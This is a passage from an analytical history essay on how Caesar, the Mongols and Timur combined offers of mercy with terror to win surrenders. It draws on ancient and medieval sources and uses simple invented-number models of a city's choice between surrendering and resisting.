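Caesar could also be brutal when he thought an example would help him. In 51 BC, near the end of his conquest of Gaul, he besieged Uxellodunum, a hill town in the south-west. His men dug tunnels to drain the town's spring, and the defenders surrendered. Caesar had the hands of everyone who had carried weapons cut off but let them live, so that people could see how he punished rebels. His officer Aulus Hirtius describes the siege in the last book of the *Gallic War*, which Hirtius added after Caesar's death.

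According to Hirtius, Caesar wanted to deter other towns from resisting. The Gauls knew that he had only one more summer in command, and if they thought they could hold out until he left, the war would never end. Caesar also believed that his mildness was so well known that nobody would put this punishment down to natural cruelty, so he could commit an atrocity without making his promises harder to believe.

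Gaul stayed largely quiet when Caesar left to fight the civil war. But Hirtius describes him spending the winter after the mutilations flattering the tribes, giving their leaders large rewards and imposing no new burdens. The Gauls were also exhausted after eight years of war. The mutilations may have had some effect, but it can't be separated from the effects of conciliation and exhaustion.

Terror had turned people against Rome before. Della Calce's study includes Livy's account of the massacre at Henna, in Sicily, during the war against Hannibal. The Roman commander suspected that the townspeople were about to change sides, and his soldiers killed them. Undecided Sicilians then went over to Carthage. Because the people of Henna had not yet rebelled, their deaths gave other towns no reason to think that loyalty would keep them safe.

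Two towns in Thessaly, in northern Greece, provide a much better test. Caesar describes both in the third book of his history of the civil war. In the summer of 48 BC, Pompey had just beaten him at Dyrrachium, on the Adriatic coast, and exaggerated reports of the defeat were spreading. One of the towns, Gomphi, had offered Caesar its support a few months earlier. Its leader, Androsthenes, now decided that Pompey would win, so he shut the gates and sent for help.

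Caesar's army was short of food. He told his soldiers that capturing the town, which was rich, would supply them and frighten the other cities. His account does not mention offering terms. His men attacked in mid-afternoon, took the town before sunset and plundered it with his permission. He then marched straight to Metropolis, the next town, and arrived before news of the attack had reached it.

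Metropolis had heard the same rumours as Gomphi and also shut its gates. Caesar brought prisoners from Gomphi up to the wall to tell the townspeople what had happened there. The townspeople then opened the gates, and Caesar took great care that nobody harmed them. He writes that the other Thessalian cities compared the fates of the two towns and submitted, except Larisa, where Pompey's ally Scipio had a large army.

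This is close to the ideal comparison of two similar cities. The reversal at Metropolis is also useful because the people changed their minds while the town, the walls and the attacking army were the same as an hour earlier. Their new information came from the prisoners.

But the prisoners told Metropolis both that Caesar had sacked a town that resisted and that his supposedly beaten army could take a walled town in an afternoon. The earlier calculation for one city's decision, with the same invented losses, helps separate the effects of these two reports. Suppose Metropolis now puts its chance of falling at 0.9. If it thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that Caesar would destroy it after an assault, it should submit only if it puts the chance of his keeping his promise above 0.845. If it is certain that he would destroy it, that threshold drops to 0.125.

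News of Caesar's strength alone could have persuaded a town to surrender, but only if it already trusted him a great deal. The sack of Gomphi made surrender sensible even for a suspicious town. His record of sparing people would have helped too, and his good treatment of Metropolis gave the remaining cities a recent example. Caesar is the only detailed source for the order of events, and he had strong reasons to tell a neat story. Larisa is a useful check on his account because the garrison there controlled the gates, so the townspeople's opinion of him hardly mattered.

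### Pardoned men who fought again

Morstein-Marx (2021), in *Caesar's Leniency*, was the first to systematically collect cases in which Caesar spared opponents during the civil war. He finds that a great many opponents accepted pardon and that none refused it when Caesar actually offered it. Some, whom Morstein-Marx calls "recidivists", accepted a pardon and then went back to the war.

Domitius, the most prominent of the prisoners Caesar released at Corfinium, later organised the defence of Massilia (modern Marseille) against him, escaped by sea, and died after commanding part of Pompey's army at the battle of Pharsalus in 48 BC. Lentulus Spinther also rejoined Pompey. Caesar captured another of the Corfinium prisoners, Vibullius Rufus, a second time in Spain, released him again and sent him to Pompey with a peace proposal.

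In the summer of 49 BC, Caesar trapped an army in Spain under two of Pompey's commanders, Afranius and Petreius. He spared both men and all their soldiers on condition that they disband and leave the province. The commanders went back to Pompey anyway, and both died in 46 BC after fighting Caesar again in Africa.

Caesar introduced a harsher rule after Pharsalus. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, Caesar executed the senators and knights he had captured and spared before, although he let each of his friends save one man. He released those who had fought him for the first time, explaining that they had supported their friend Pompey and had never received a favour from Caesar. He enrolled the ordinary soldiers in his own legions.

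This was a sensible fix to the policy. Enemies could still surrender safely the first time, and the threat of death gave those Caesar pardoned a reason not to fight again. The rule applied only to men who had personally accepted mercy, so nobody could call it a general purge. But Caesar did not enforce it strictly. Mommsen, in his nineteenth-century *History of Rome*, concluded that Caesar executed only a very few of the many men who had gone back to fighting. Almost everyone else could recover his freedom and property by petitioning.

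Caesar kept pardoning people after he had beaten the main armies against him. In 46 BC he allowed the return of Marcus Marcellus, who as consul had tried to end Caesar's command in Gaul. Ducos reports that towards the end of his life Caesar allowed all the remaining exiles to come home and hold office. Curio's warning had not come true. Caesar had few enemies left to impress by then, so these pardons are some evidence that he wanted a real settlement as well as a quick victory.

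### Whether a pardon was an insult

Many modern historians argue that Caesar's pardons humiliated the men who received them. Roman senators competed for office as equals, and by sparing a man's life Caesar claimed the right to take it. Montesquieu wrote in 1734 that Caesar's clemency was insulting because he seemed to think people beneath punishment rather than to forgive them. The French scholar Michel Rambaud, whom Ducos quotes, called it a slap in the face for good citizens, coming from a governor who was breaking the law. Barceló argues that nobody in a republic has the power to pardon political opponents, so Caesar was already acting as a king. *Moderatio and Clementia in Late Roman Republic and Early Principate* (dos Santos, 2023) also connects clemency with the autocratic power that came out of the civil wars.

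Dickinson College Commentaries, in its notes on one of Cicero's speeches against Mark Antony, adds that a man Caesar spared would probably resent being permanently obliged to him. Romans expected to return favours, and a man could never return the favour of having his life spared.

The main ancient witness for this view is Cato, Caesar's strictest opponent, who killed himself at Utica in Africa in 46 BC as Caesar approached. In Plutarch's biography, Cato says he does not want to owe a tyrant anything for an illegal act, since Caesar has no right to save people he has no right to rule. But Plutarch wrote about 150 years later, when Cato had become a hero of lost liberty.

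Konstan (2005), in *Clemency as a Virtue*, replied that Romans regarded clemency as a good quality. Morstein-Marx builds on this argument and calls clemency an unimpeachably republican virtue. He argues that if pardon had been such an insult, more people would have refused it. He adds that pardoned men would hardly have gone back to fighting Caesar so easily if they had felt crushed by obligation to him, and that any gratitude they felt must have been slight. He reads Caesar's letter to Oppius and Balbus as a plausible attempt to limit the bloodshed and repair a divided community, and sees no hidden plan for monarchy in it.

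Morstein-Marx is persuasive about the letter, which Caesar wrote while he was still trying to negotiate. His argument from the number of acceptances is weaker. A man facing death or permanent exile may accept a pardon and resent it. Cicero's letters from 46 BC show him urging exiles to ask for a pardon, which suggests that some were reluctant. Going back to war also fits with resentment, and might even be a way to escape the obligation to Caesar.

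The meaning of Caesar's pardons may have changed. At Corfinium in 49 BC he was one of two rival commanders, and the prisoners he released could go to the other side. By 45 BC there was no other side. The Senate voted him a temple to his clemency, and the next year a Roman coin showed a temple with the words *Clementia Caesaris*. Pardons that had once been a general's favour to captured opponents may now have reminded citizens that their ruler could have kept them out of their own city.

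### The assassination and the triumvirs' edict

On 15 March 44 BC a group of senators stabbed Caesar to death. The best-known of them, Marcus Brutus and Gaius Cassius, had fought for Pompey, and Caesar had pardoned them and helped them to high office. Two other leading conspirators, Decimus Brutus and Gaius Trebonius, had never needed a pardon, because they had been Caesar's officers in Gaul and had fought for him in the civil war. Even if he had executed every prisoner he took, these two would still have been close enough to kill him. They also had more recent grievances. About a month before the murder Caesar had become dictator for life, and ambitious men could see that they would never again compete freely for power.

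In November 43 BC Mark Antony, Lepidus and Caesar's heir Octavian, known as the triumvirs, took control of Rome and revived Sulla's proscription. Appian, in his history of the civil wars, gives what he says is a Greek translation of their edict. In it they blame Caesar's death on treacherous men who begged him for mercy, received it along with offices and gifts, and then plotted against him. The triumvirs say that kindness could not cure such malice, so they will strike first.

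The triumvirs' proscription edict offered 25,000 drachmas to a free man who brought in a proscribed person's head, and 10,000 drachmas and freedom to a slave who did so. The triumvirs also promised to punish only the worst offenders and to kill fewer people than Sulla had. The public had reason to doubt them, because a few days earlier the consul Pedius had published a list of seventeen names and promised that there would be no more. Pedius did not know the triumvirs' plans, and he died of exhaustion the following night. Appian puts the total at about 300 senators and 2,000 knights. Cicero, who had worried in 49 BC that Caesar would order proscriptions, was one of the first to die.

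The triumvirs also needed money for a war against Brutus and Cassius, and proscription let them seize rich men's estates. Each had private enemies too. Caesar's murder gave them a respectable explanation for killings they would probably have carried out anyway.

The comparison between Sulla and Caesar was still powerful, since Sulla had killed his enemies and died naturally, while Caesar had spared his and was assassinated at a meeting of the Senate. But the two cases differ in more than clemency, because Sulla had also given up his dictatorship and Caesar had made his permanent.

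Caesar's policy worked well as a way of winning the war. It gave towns and ordinary soldiers a safe way to change sides, and it was most effective in places like Metropolis, where people had also just seen what happened to those who fought. It was less successful with senators, who could fight him more than once at little risk, and it could not make them accept his rule. Winning acceptance had been part of the policy's purpose, since Caesar had promised in his letter to Oppius and Balbus to seek both a lasting victory and the goodwill of everyone. He achieved the victory but not the goodwill.

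The triumvirs soon had the opposite problem, because many of the people they had proscribed escaped to Sicily, where Pompey's son Sextus had a fleet. He offered anyone who saved a proscribed man twice what the triumvirs paid for killing one. By 39 BC his ships were stopping grain from reaching Rome, and Octavian and Antony had to make peace with him. They agreed to let the surviving fugitives come home, except for Caesar's assassins. Octavian later ruled alone as the emperor Augustus, and in his account of his achievements he boasted of a shield that the Senate and people had given him for his courage, clemency, justice and piety.

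## Mongol orders of submission and what followed them, 1206 to 1260

Whereas Caesar's enemies had to judge one man's character, the Mongols put their two-part offer into standard written orders, which generals carried to cities where people knew almost nothing about the Mongols. In 1206 the tribes of the Mongolian steppe recognised a chief named Temüjin as their ruler, with the title Chinggis Khan (often spelled Genghis). When he died in 1227, his empire stretched from northern China to the Caspian Sea. By 1260 his grandsons' armies had taken Kyiv, Baghdad and Damascus.

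### An order from heaven

In 1218 Sultan Muhammad of Khwarazm, who ruled much of Central Asia and Iran, murdered a party of Mongol envoys. The historian Sinor (1999) calls this a fatal mistake. Chinggis invaded, and Muhammad spread his troops among his cities and fled. The fullest account of the war is *The History of the World-Conqueror*, which Juvaini, a Persian official in Mongol service, finished around 1260 (English translation, 1958).

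In May 1220 the generals Jebe and Sübetei, hunting for the sultan, reached Nishapur, in what is now north-eastern Iran. According to Juvaini, they demanded food and left the city a copy of an order from Chinggis. In it, Chinggis declared that God had given him the whole earth. He promised mercy to anyone who submitted, along with his wives, children and household, and warned that anyone who did not would "perish together with all his wives and children and kinsmen".

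In the Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*, the legal scholar Samuel White explains that because the Mongols claimed the khan already owned the world, they regarded people who fought him as rebels. They called a place that resisted a "bad city". White also cites a rule from the Yasa, the Mongol law code, against making peace with any people who had not submitted. The Yasa survives only in fragments.

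The claim made the threat more believable, because a khan who said he was enforcing heaven's decision would look weak if he spared a defiant city. It also eased the last-target problem, since a ruler who claims the whole world always has another target. But Juvaini wrote about forty years after the events at Nishapur, and he may have given the order the wording of his own time.

By the 1230s the Mongols were certainly making such claims to kings. Julian, a Dominican friar, reports in *Letter on the Life of the Tartars* that in 1237 a Russian prince captured Mongol envoys on their way to Hungary and gave him their letter. Julian took the warning west. In the letter, which Sinor quotes, the khan calls himself the messenger of the heavenly king, with power to raise up those who submit and cast down those who oppose him. He complains that he has sent messengers thirty times and that none has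 come back. He orders King Béla IV to stop protecting the Cumans, a nomadic people also known as Kipchaks, whom he calls his slaves. He adds that the Cumans could escape more easily than Béla, because they live in tents and the Hungarians live in houses.

### What a city had to hand over

In 1267 Chinggis's grandson Khubilai sent the ruler of Annam, in what is now northern Vietnam, the terms of submission. The ruler had to come to court in person, send sons or younger brothers as hostages, register his population, supply troops, pay taxes and accept a resident Mongol overseer. The Mongols had made many of these demands during the earlier conquests. A small town might only have to feed the army, lose its citadel and provide men for the next siege.

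Each demand gave the Mongols a reason to spare a submitted city. They could tax and conscript only living people. At Nur, a town near Bukhara, Chinggis asked how much tax the sultan used to collect and demanded the same amount, 1,500 dinars. The women's earrings covered half of it. A census identified taxpayers and craftsmen, whom the khan could share out among his relatives, so a massacre would have meant a loss for the relatives too. Hostages gave the Mongols leverage over a ruler only while he was alive and had something to govern. An overseer had his own position to protect, and he could argue for the city when an angry army arrived.

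According to Juvaini, Bukhara rebelled in 1238 or 1239 under a sieve-maker who claimed magical powers. The rebels drove out a Mongol force and killed nearly 10,000 people. The Mongols returned with a larger army, killed about 20,000 rebels and prepared to massacre the inhabitants and plunder the city. Mahmud Yalavach, the governor, objected that a few ignorant people were no reason to destroy a city he had worked so long to restore. He persuaded the commanders to refer the matter to Ögedei, Chinggis's son and successor, who pardoned the city.

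The demand for troops was more dangerous for the people who submitted. Plano Carpini, a Franciscan friar whom Pope Innocent IV sent to the Mongols in 1245, describes in *History of the Mongols* how they put captives in the front line and killed any who did not fight bravely. Samarkand had to supply men several times after its surrender, and Juvaini blames these levies for the ruin of the surrounding country.

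In the earlier example with invented numbers, a city loses 20 if it submits and 100 if it is destroyed. If conscription raises the loss from submitting to 50, a city with an even chance of holding out gains nothing by submitting, even if it trusts the promise completely, because it loses 50 on average either way.

### Bukhara and Samarkand, 1220

The table summarises what happened to the campaign's six best-known cities. Most of it follows Juvaini, but he says little about Herat, so the Herat row relies on a later local historian.

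| City | What the Mongols offered | What the city did | What the Mongols did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukhara, early 1220 | Juvaini records no summons | Opened its gates, but the citadel fought | Killed the garrison, spared and conscripted civilians |
| Samarkand, spring 1220 | Promises to a delegation | Fought for a few days, then opened its gates | Killed the Turkish troops, took craftsmen and conscripts, ransomed the rest |
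| Balkh, 1220–21 | Mercy for submission | Submitted twice | Spared the people the first time, killed them the second |
| Merv, February 1221 | Promises when it asked for quarter | Fought briefly, then surrendered | Killed nearly everyone |
| Nishapur, 1220–21 | Mercy, in a written order | Fed the Mongols, later fought them | Refused a late surrender and killed nearly everyone |
| Herat, 1221–22 | Mercy for civilians | Surrendered, then revolted | Spared civilians at first, killed them after the revolt |

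On the road to Bukhara, Chinggis sent a Muslim envoy named Danishmand to the small town of Zarnuq. When some of the townspeople wanted to attack him, he shouted that he was a Muslim and the son of a Muslim, and that if they resisted, their citadel would be level ground within an hour. Before they came out, they made him agree to answer personally for any harm they suffered. They could not enforce this promise, but as a fellow Muslim he might have feared God's judgement if he broke it. The Mongols flattened the citadel, counted the people, took the young men to fight at Bukhara and sent everyone else home.

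The people of Nur hesitated because they did not believe Chinggis had come in person and they still feared the sultan. They finally agreed to walk out and leave their houses for the army to loot, keeping their livestock and what they needed for farming. The Mongols kept to the agreement and harmed nobody. Both towns were small and near a much larger target, so by sparing them Chinggis could show that he kept promises while giving up little.

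At Bukhara most of the garrison rode out, and the Mongols destroyed it at the river Oxus. The townspeople opened the gates the next day. Chinggis assembled 280 rich men and told them they must have committed great sins, because otherwise God would not have sent a punishment like him. He gave each group of them a guard so that soldiers would not rob them while his officials collected their money. But troops in the citadel were still fighting, so he burned the town to get at them. He forced townsmen to join the assault, killed the garrison and conscripted the fit men who were left.

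A refugee from Bukhara reached Khurasan, the region that included Merv, Nishapur, Balkh and Herat. When people asked him what had happened, he replied, "They came, they sapped, they burnt, they slew, they plundered and they departed." Juvaini admired the reply for its brevity. The refugee did not mention that Chinggis had spared most of the civilians, a fact that might have persuaded another city to surrender.

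Samarkand had far more defenders, 110,000 according to Juvaini, as well as twenty war elephants. After several days of fighting, the judge and the chief religious scholar went to Chinggis, received promises and opened a gate. The Mongols let these two men protect their dependants, more than 50,000 people, while soldiers emptied and plundered the other houses. The Mongols took the citadel soon afterwards. They shaved the front of the Turkish soldiers' heads in the Mongol style, to calm them by suggesting they were joining the army, and killed them all that night.

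The Mongols then took 30,000 craftsmen and about the same number of conscripts, and let the remaining people return in exchange for 200,000 dinars. So civilians who surrendered at Bukhara and Samarkand usually lived, while professional soldiers died whether they surrendered or not. A garrison that understood this had a strong reason to keep fighting and to stop the townspeople from opening the gates.

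### Balkh, Merv, Nishapur and Herat

Juvaini contrasts these two cities with Khurasan, where armies came back repeatedly to plunder and kill. Balkh, in what is now northern Afghanistan, had already fed Jebe and Sübetei and accepted an overseer. When Chinggis arrived, its leaders brought him presents, but he ordered everyone out onto the plain for a census and had them killed. Juvaini writes that he did this because the sultan's son, Jalal al-Din, was still fighting in the region, so the Mongols could not trust anyone there who submitted.

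Punishing Balkh despite its submission would be the Mongols' worst breach of their offer in the whole campaign, but it may not have happened that way. Ibn al-Athir, an Arab historian writing in Mosul at the time, says the people of Balkh asked for mercy and received it. A group of Chinese Daoists passed the city in 1222 and heard that its people had recently rebelled and been removed, though dogs were still barking in the streets. Perhaps Balkh submitted, revolted and then suffered the punishment the Mongols had threatened.

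Merv, in what is now Turkmenistan, is a clearer case of bad faith. Its leaders had quarrelled for months over whether to submit. The governor, Mujir al-Mulk, had a leading cleric killed for writing secretly to the Mongol side, and his allies paraded sixty captured Mongols through the streets before executing them. In February 1221 Chinggis's youngest son, Tolui, arrived with a large army. He spent six days inspecting the defences and drove back two sorties on the seventh. The governor asked for quarter, received reassuring promises and went out with presents.

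Tolui made him list 200 rich citizens and forced them to reveal where they had buried their money. The population took four days and nights to leave the city. Tolui kept 400 craftsmen and some children and divided the rest among his soldiers and conscripts to kill. Men from Sarakhs, a nearby town that had submitted, were especially cruel, because people from Merv had helped kill their judge. When about 5,000 survivors came out of hiding, a party from the Mongol rearguard arrived and wanted "their share of slaughter". They told each survivor to bring out a skirtful of grain, then killed most of them.

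Sultan Muhammad, Nishapur's ruler, stopped in the city in April 1220 and urged the people to scatter, warning that the Mongols would kill everyone and that walls would not stop them. The people refused to leave their homes. When Jebe and Sübetei came, the townspeople gave them food and received the written order. Jebe also told them to pull down their walls and feed every Mongol force that passed.

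One commander's promise is of limited use if others keep arriving. If each commander keeps the promise nine times in ten, the chance that five in a row keep it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. In the earlier calculation, a city with an even chance of holding out needed at least a 0.625 chance that the promise would be kept to make submission worthwhile. If it could foresee all five visits, it would therefore do better to fight the first commander.

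The citizens of Nishapur changed their minds about submitting after false rumours that the sultan had won a victory. Militiamen at nearby Tus killed the Mongol overseer and sent his head to Nishapur. In November an arrow from the walls killed Toghachar, a son-in-law of Chinggis. Tolui came in April 1221, and this time the citizens sent their chief judge to offer tribute. Tolui refused and kept the judge. His men stormed the city within a few days and killed nearly everyone in it, including the cats and dogs. Toghachar's widow came in with her escort to kill the survivors, apart from 400 craftsmen.

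The killing at Nishapur fits the original threat, because the city had submitted and then fought. Tolui also treated the offer as expired. Unlike the Aduatuci, who could watch for Caesar's ram, the people of Nishapur had no similar sign of when it was too late to submit.

Herat, in western Afghanistan, received the most lenient treatment at first. The local historian Sayfi, writing about a century later, says Tolui promised mercy after several days of fighting, killed 12,000 soldiers loyal to Jalal al-Din and spared everyone else. Jalal al-Din then beat a Mongol army at Parwan, near Kabul. When the news reached Herat, the people killed their governor and Mongol overseer. Another Mongol army besieged the city for months and massacred its people in 1222. In a different version by the historian Juzjani, noted by Juvaini's translator, the Mongols kill the whole population after an eight-month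 siege. If Sayfi is right, Herat's people had seen the Mongols keep their promise and revolted because they thought the Mongols were losing.

### How many people died

Sayfi puts the dead at Herat at 1.6 million. For Merv, Juvaini reports that a respected descendant of the Prophet and some companions spent thirteen days counting bodies and reached more than 1.3 million, excluding people who had died in hiding places or villages. That would be at least 100,000 bodies a day, or more than two every second if they worked twelve hours a day.

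The figures also conflict with the rest of Juvaini's story. He writes that people from the countryside, drawn by Merv's remaining wealth, filled the city again within months, and that the Mongols then killed another 100,000 there. For Urgench, the capital of Khwarazm, he heard a death toll so large that he did not believe it and left it out, though he does report that each soldier there had to kill 24 people.

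The numbers are useless as counts, but the massacres may still have been large. Juvaini, who worked for the Mongols and travelled through Khurasan, believed that its population would not recover to a tenth of its former size even if people went on having children until Judgement Day. He also thought Bukhara had largely recovered by 1260, so he was not describing every conquered city in the same way.

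The Mongols' reputation depended more on how many people they were believed to have killed than on the true number. The Lieber Institute essay describes their reputation for brutality as partly true and partly their own propaganda. Survivors also had reasons to exaggerate, since a huge death toll conveyed their horror and made defeat seem less shameful.

### The surrender after the Kalka

After the sultan's death, Jebe and Sübetei rode north through the Caucasus. On the steppe beyond, as Sinor describes, they faced an alliance of Kipchaks and Alans. They told the Kipchaks that Mongols and Kipchaks were of the same race and that the Alans were strangers. After the Kipchaks abandoned their allies, the Mongols defeated the Alans and then attacked the Kipchaks.

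The Kipchak prince Köten fled to his son-in-law, one of the princes of Rus', the Slavic lands around Kyiv. He warned the princes that the Mongols had taken his land and would take theirs next. According to the Novgorod chronicle, the princes killed the Mongol envoys who came to talk them out of fighting. In 1223 the Mongols defeated the Rus' and Kipchak army near the river Kalka, in what is now eastern Ukraine. The prince of Kyiv held a fortified camp for three days, then surrendered after the Mongols promised to spare his men. The Mongols killed the men and laid the princes under planks, where they suffocated while the victors feasted on top. White connects this method with a Mongol taboo against shedding royal blood.

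The murder of their envoys may explain why the Mongols wanted revenge, but they had still broken their promise. They also had less to lose by breaking it than an army that planned to attack Kyiv next. In Sinor's account, Jebe and Sübetei had to rejoin Chinggis on a timetable, and they soon went home. They had no city to persuade to surrender in the next few months, so a reputation for keeping promises was worth little to them, and any harm from losing it would fall on whoever came back later.

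Plano Carpini warned Europeans about this kind of deception. He wrote that the Mongols would use promises to coax people out of a fortress to be counted, then kill everyone they did not want as craftsmen or slaves. Juvaini tells nearly the same story about the census at Balkh. Carpini was trying to persuade Christians to fight, so he had no reason to dwell on towns like Nur. But his warning spread among the people the Mongols wanted to surrender.

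Carpini also argued that no single kingdom could resist the Mongols, because they forced the people of one conquered province to fight the next. They took young men from Zarnuq to Bukhara, Bukharans to Samarkand, and men from Samarkand to Khurasan and Khwarazm. Each surrender therefore made the next city more likely to fall. Carpini advised neighbouring rulers to unite before the Mongols came, arm their men with crossbows, post spies on every side and stay together when the Mongols seemed to retreat.

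### Policy or appetite

There is good evidence that Mongol commanders knew a rule about punishing resistance and expected to apply it. When Kaifeng, the last great capital of northern China's Jin dynasty, was about to fall in 1233, the Mongol commander Sübetei asked to massacre its people. According to the official history of the Mongol dynasty in China, he cited an established rule that people who shot arrows or threw stones during a siege had defied the khan's orders and had to die. Yelü Chucai, a minister of the khan Ögedei, replied that the army had fought for decades to gain land and people, and that land without people was useless. Ögedei relented and punished only the Jin ruling family.

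The Lieber Institute essay presents the killing as a way to reduce Mongol losses and increase profit. White rejects the historian J. J. Saunders's view that the destruction came from a blind hatred of cities. He argues that the Mongols wanted the cities' wealth and used captives as labourers, craftsmen or siege troops until they were no longer useful. Officers also separated craftsmen from everyone else and gave each soldier a quota of people to kill, which counts against simple rage as the explanation.

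Suppose, using invented numbers, that destroying a city costs a conqueror 50 in future taxes and each siege he avoids saves him 10. He gains if the massacre causes more than five extra surrenders. If he has 50 cities ahead of him, it must raise each city's chance of surrendering by more than 10 percentage points. If he has only five, he can at best break even. In 1220 Chinggis had many cities ahead of him, and he may have cared little about Khurasan's future taxes if he did not expect to stay.

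But many of the killings Juvaini describes have simpler motives. At Bamiyan, in present-day Afghanistan, a bolt from the walls killed Chinggis's favourite grandson, and Chinggis ordered his men to kill every living thing. At Tirmidh, on the Oxus, a woman offered a pearl for her life and said she had swallowed it. The soldiers cut her open and found several, so Chinggis ordered them to cut open all the dead. Near the Indus, according to Juvaini, he made his prisoners clean a lot of rice for the army and then had them killed. The historian Vasily Barthold doubted the rice story, which people later told about Timur too.

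At Zava, in Khurasan, the people refused to supply food and shut their gates. Jebe and Sübetei, who were in a hurry, rode on. When the townspeople beat drums and shouted insults after them, the Mongols turned round, took the place on the third day and killed everyone they found. The refusal alone had not made the generals attack, and a strong town could often defy them without being attacked. Juvaini himself qualifies the rule when he writes that on this march they showed no mercy to places that refused to submit if those places were easy to attack.

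Juvaini also had reasons to make events look orderly and fated, because he was writing for the conquerors. *Juvaini's Account of Jalal al-Din Khwarazmshah and the Crossing of the Indus* (Melville 2021) compares his version of one episode with two earlier ones. In Juvaini's version, Jalal al-Din escapes Chinggis by leaping into the river on his horse, and Chinggis tells his sons that a father should have such a son. Melville regards the remark as invented. Ibn al-Athir, writing much nearer the time, says the Mongols suffered the heavier losses and drew back, and the Muslims then crossed by boat. Jalal al-Din's secretary, Nasawi, says the women of the sultan's family begged the sultan to kill them before the Mongols could seize them, and he did. Juvaini says the Mongols captured them.

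Juvaini invented dialogue, which makes his explanations less reliable than his outline of events. He may still be right about which cities surrendered, but his explanations are the main evidence for motives in 1220 and 1221.

The Mongols probably did have a rule of sparing those who submitted and destroying those who resisted, but commanders applied it unevenly. Chinggis followed it fairly closely with civilians at Zarnuq, Nur, Bukhara and Samarkand. In Khurasan the killing went well beyond it. The people of Ghazna, south of Kabul, submitted voluntarily after Jalal al-Din's defeat on the Indus, but Ögedei set the craftsmen aside, killed the other inhabitants and destroyed the town. This made no sense as a way to win surrenders, because it showed people in other cities that opening their gates might not help, but it does make sense if the Mongols mainly wanted to leave nobody behind them who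 could support Jalal al-Din.

### Whether fear brought earlier surrenders

Surrenders did not increase steadily during the campaign of 1219 to 1222, as they should have if the reputation worked as a policy and news of it was spreading. Urgench fought street by street after Bukhara and Samarkand had fallen, although the Mongols sent its people promises and threats every day. Tirmidh, Talaqan and Bamiyan also refused to submit. But Juvaini reports that the peoples near the Indus all sent envoys to submit in the winter after Jalal al-Din's defeat. They had just seen the Mongols destroy the last army that could have helped them, so Mongol strength alone might explain their submission.

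Nomads further west responded to the same threat in different ways. Sinor describes a Kipchak chief who made the long journey to Ögedei's court to submit before the Mongols attacked, and whose son then gave in, apparently without a fight. Another chief, Bachman, hid in the marshes of the Volga until the Mongols caught and killed him. Köten asked Hungary for asylum and brought about 40,000 warriors with him. Julian reports that the Mordvins, a people of the middle Volga, had two rulers. One submitted with all his people, while the other took a small following to strong places to hold out.

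The main Rus' cities fought in the winter of 1237 to 1238, fourteen years after the battle of the Kalka River. Ryazan fell in December, and by early March the Mongols had taken fourteen cities. The broken promise at the Kalka may have discouraged surrender, but the Rus' princes were also used to nomad raiders who eventually went home.

In Hungary, fear often produced panic rather than surrender. The Lieber Institute essay quotes Roger of Torre Maggiore, a churchman whom the Mongols held captive. He saw people too frightened to control their hands or lift their arms. This panic helped the Mongols by weakening the defence, even though nobody had accepted their offer.

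The Mongols destroyed Béla's army at Mohi in April 1241 and crossed the frozen Danube the next winter. They burned Esztergom but could not take its citadel, and the fortified abbey of Pannonhalma and the town of Székesfehérvár also held out. Strong walls and difficult ground saved some Hungarians, though the khan had mocked them for living behind walls they could not carry away. The Mongols left in the spring of 1242, and Béla spent much of the rest of his reign encouraging his nobles to build stone castles.

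The Song dynasty in southern China resisted for more than forty years. Its people knew what the Mongols had done in the north, but they had large armies, river fleets and fortified hills. The khan Möngke died in 1259 while besieging the hill fort of Diaoyu, which held out until 1279. The surrender most useful to the Mongols was that of the fortress city of Xiangyang in 1273, after a siege of about five years. Khubilai gave its commander, Lü Wenhuan, a high post, and Lü then helped persuade other Song officers, many of them his relatives or old colleagues, to change sides. The Mongols massacred the people of Changzhou when it resisted in 1275, so Song commanders had by then seen Khubilai both reward surrender and punish resistance. The Song court surrendered its capital, Hangzhou, the next year.

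Möngke had also sent his brother Hülegü to conquer the Middle East. White quotes Möngke's instructions to treat everyone who submitted with kindness and humiliate everyone who resisted. Hülegü told the caliph al-Musta'sim, the religious head of Sunni Islam, to pull down the walls of Baghdad and come to him in person. The caliph refused. Hülegü's army broke into the defences within days, and the caliph surrendered in February 1258. According to the later historian and vizier Rashid al-Din, the Mongols told Baghdad's soldiers to come out so that they could leave for Syria, then killed them. They sacked the city for about a week and executed the caliph. Hülegü later boasted to the king of France that he had killed more than 200,000 people.

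The Iraqi town of Hilla sent a delegation to welcome the Mongols, and they spared it. Wasit, another Iraqi town, resisted, and Rashid al-Din puts the dead there at about 40,000. The comparison is rough because Hilla was largely Shia and had little loyalty to a Sunni caliph, so its people had less reason to fight even without a Mongol threat.

The Syrian campaign of 1260 looks more like an effect of reputation. Aleppo refused to surrender in January, and the Mongols stormed and sacked it. Hama then sent them its keys, and the leading citizens of Damascus surrendered without a siege. The Mongols spared the people there. The ruler of Damascus had also fled with his army, which left the citizens little to fight with. According to the Lieber Institute essay, the fire at Aleppo's Great Mosque seems to have been the work of Armenian allies acting against orders, so even a general who wanted to control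 the violence could not always do so.

Later that year Hülegü's envoys brought the same demand to Cairo. Sultan Qutuz killed them and marched into Palestine. Hülegü had already withdrawn with most of his troops because of Möngke's death, and in September Qutuz defeated the remaining force at Ayn Jalut. Many of the Egyptian soldiers were Kipchaks whom slave traders had sold after the Mongols conquered the steppe, and they had little reason to expect mercy from a khan who called their people his slaves.

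## Sieges from Timur to Wellington, and the pirates' black flag

Timur (Tamerlane) began his conquests from Samarkand around 1370 and presented himself as the restorer of the Mongol empire. He offered cities much the same terms as the Mongols had, but a city that submitted owed him *mal-i aman*, or money for safety. His officers took over the gates, kept most of the army outside and sent collectors through the streets. This gave Timur much of the profit of a sack and left him a city to tax. It also gave him more reason to protect the inhabitants before they paid than after.

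Isfahan, in central Iran, surrendered on these terms in 1387. One night, while the collectors were still at work, some of the townspeople rose and killed many of them. Timur sent the army in and ordered each unit to deliver a fixed number of heads. According to the Persian historian Yazdi, some soldiers who did not want to kill fellow Muslims bought heads from others, at a price that fell from twenty dinars to half a dinar. Yazdi gives a total of 70,000 heads. Another historian, Hafiz-i Abru, walked around roughly half the city and counted 28 towers of about 1,500 heads each, or about 42,000 heads. Because his count covered only half the city, Yazdi's total is at least possible.

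Timur kept his word at Isfahan, sparing the city when it submitted and destroying it when it rebelled. Shiraz, the next large city to the south, surrendered within weeks and paid its ransom. But its ruler had already fled. After Timur left, a prince of the same family seized both cities, and he died fighting Timur in 1393.

Timur was less reliable later. At Damascus in 1401, leading citizens agreed to pay a million dinars. When they brought the money, he claimed they owed ten times as much, and his army eventually sacked and burned the city. Hostile writers report that at Sivas, in Anatolia, he promised the garrison he would shed no blood and then buried the men alive.

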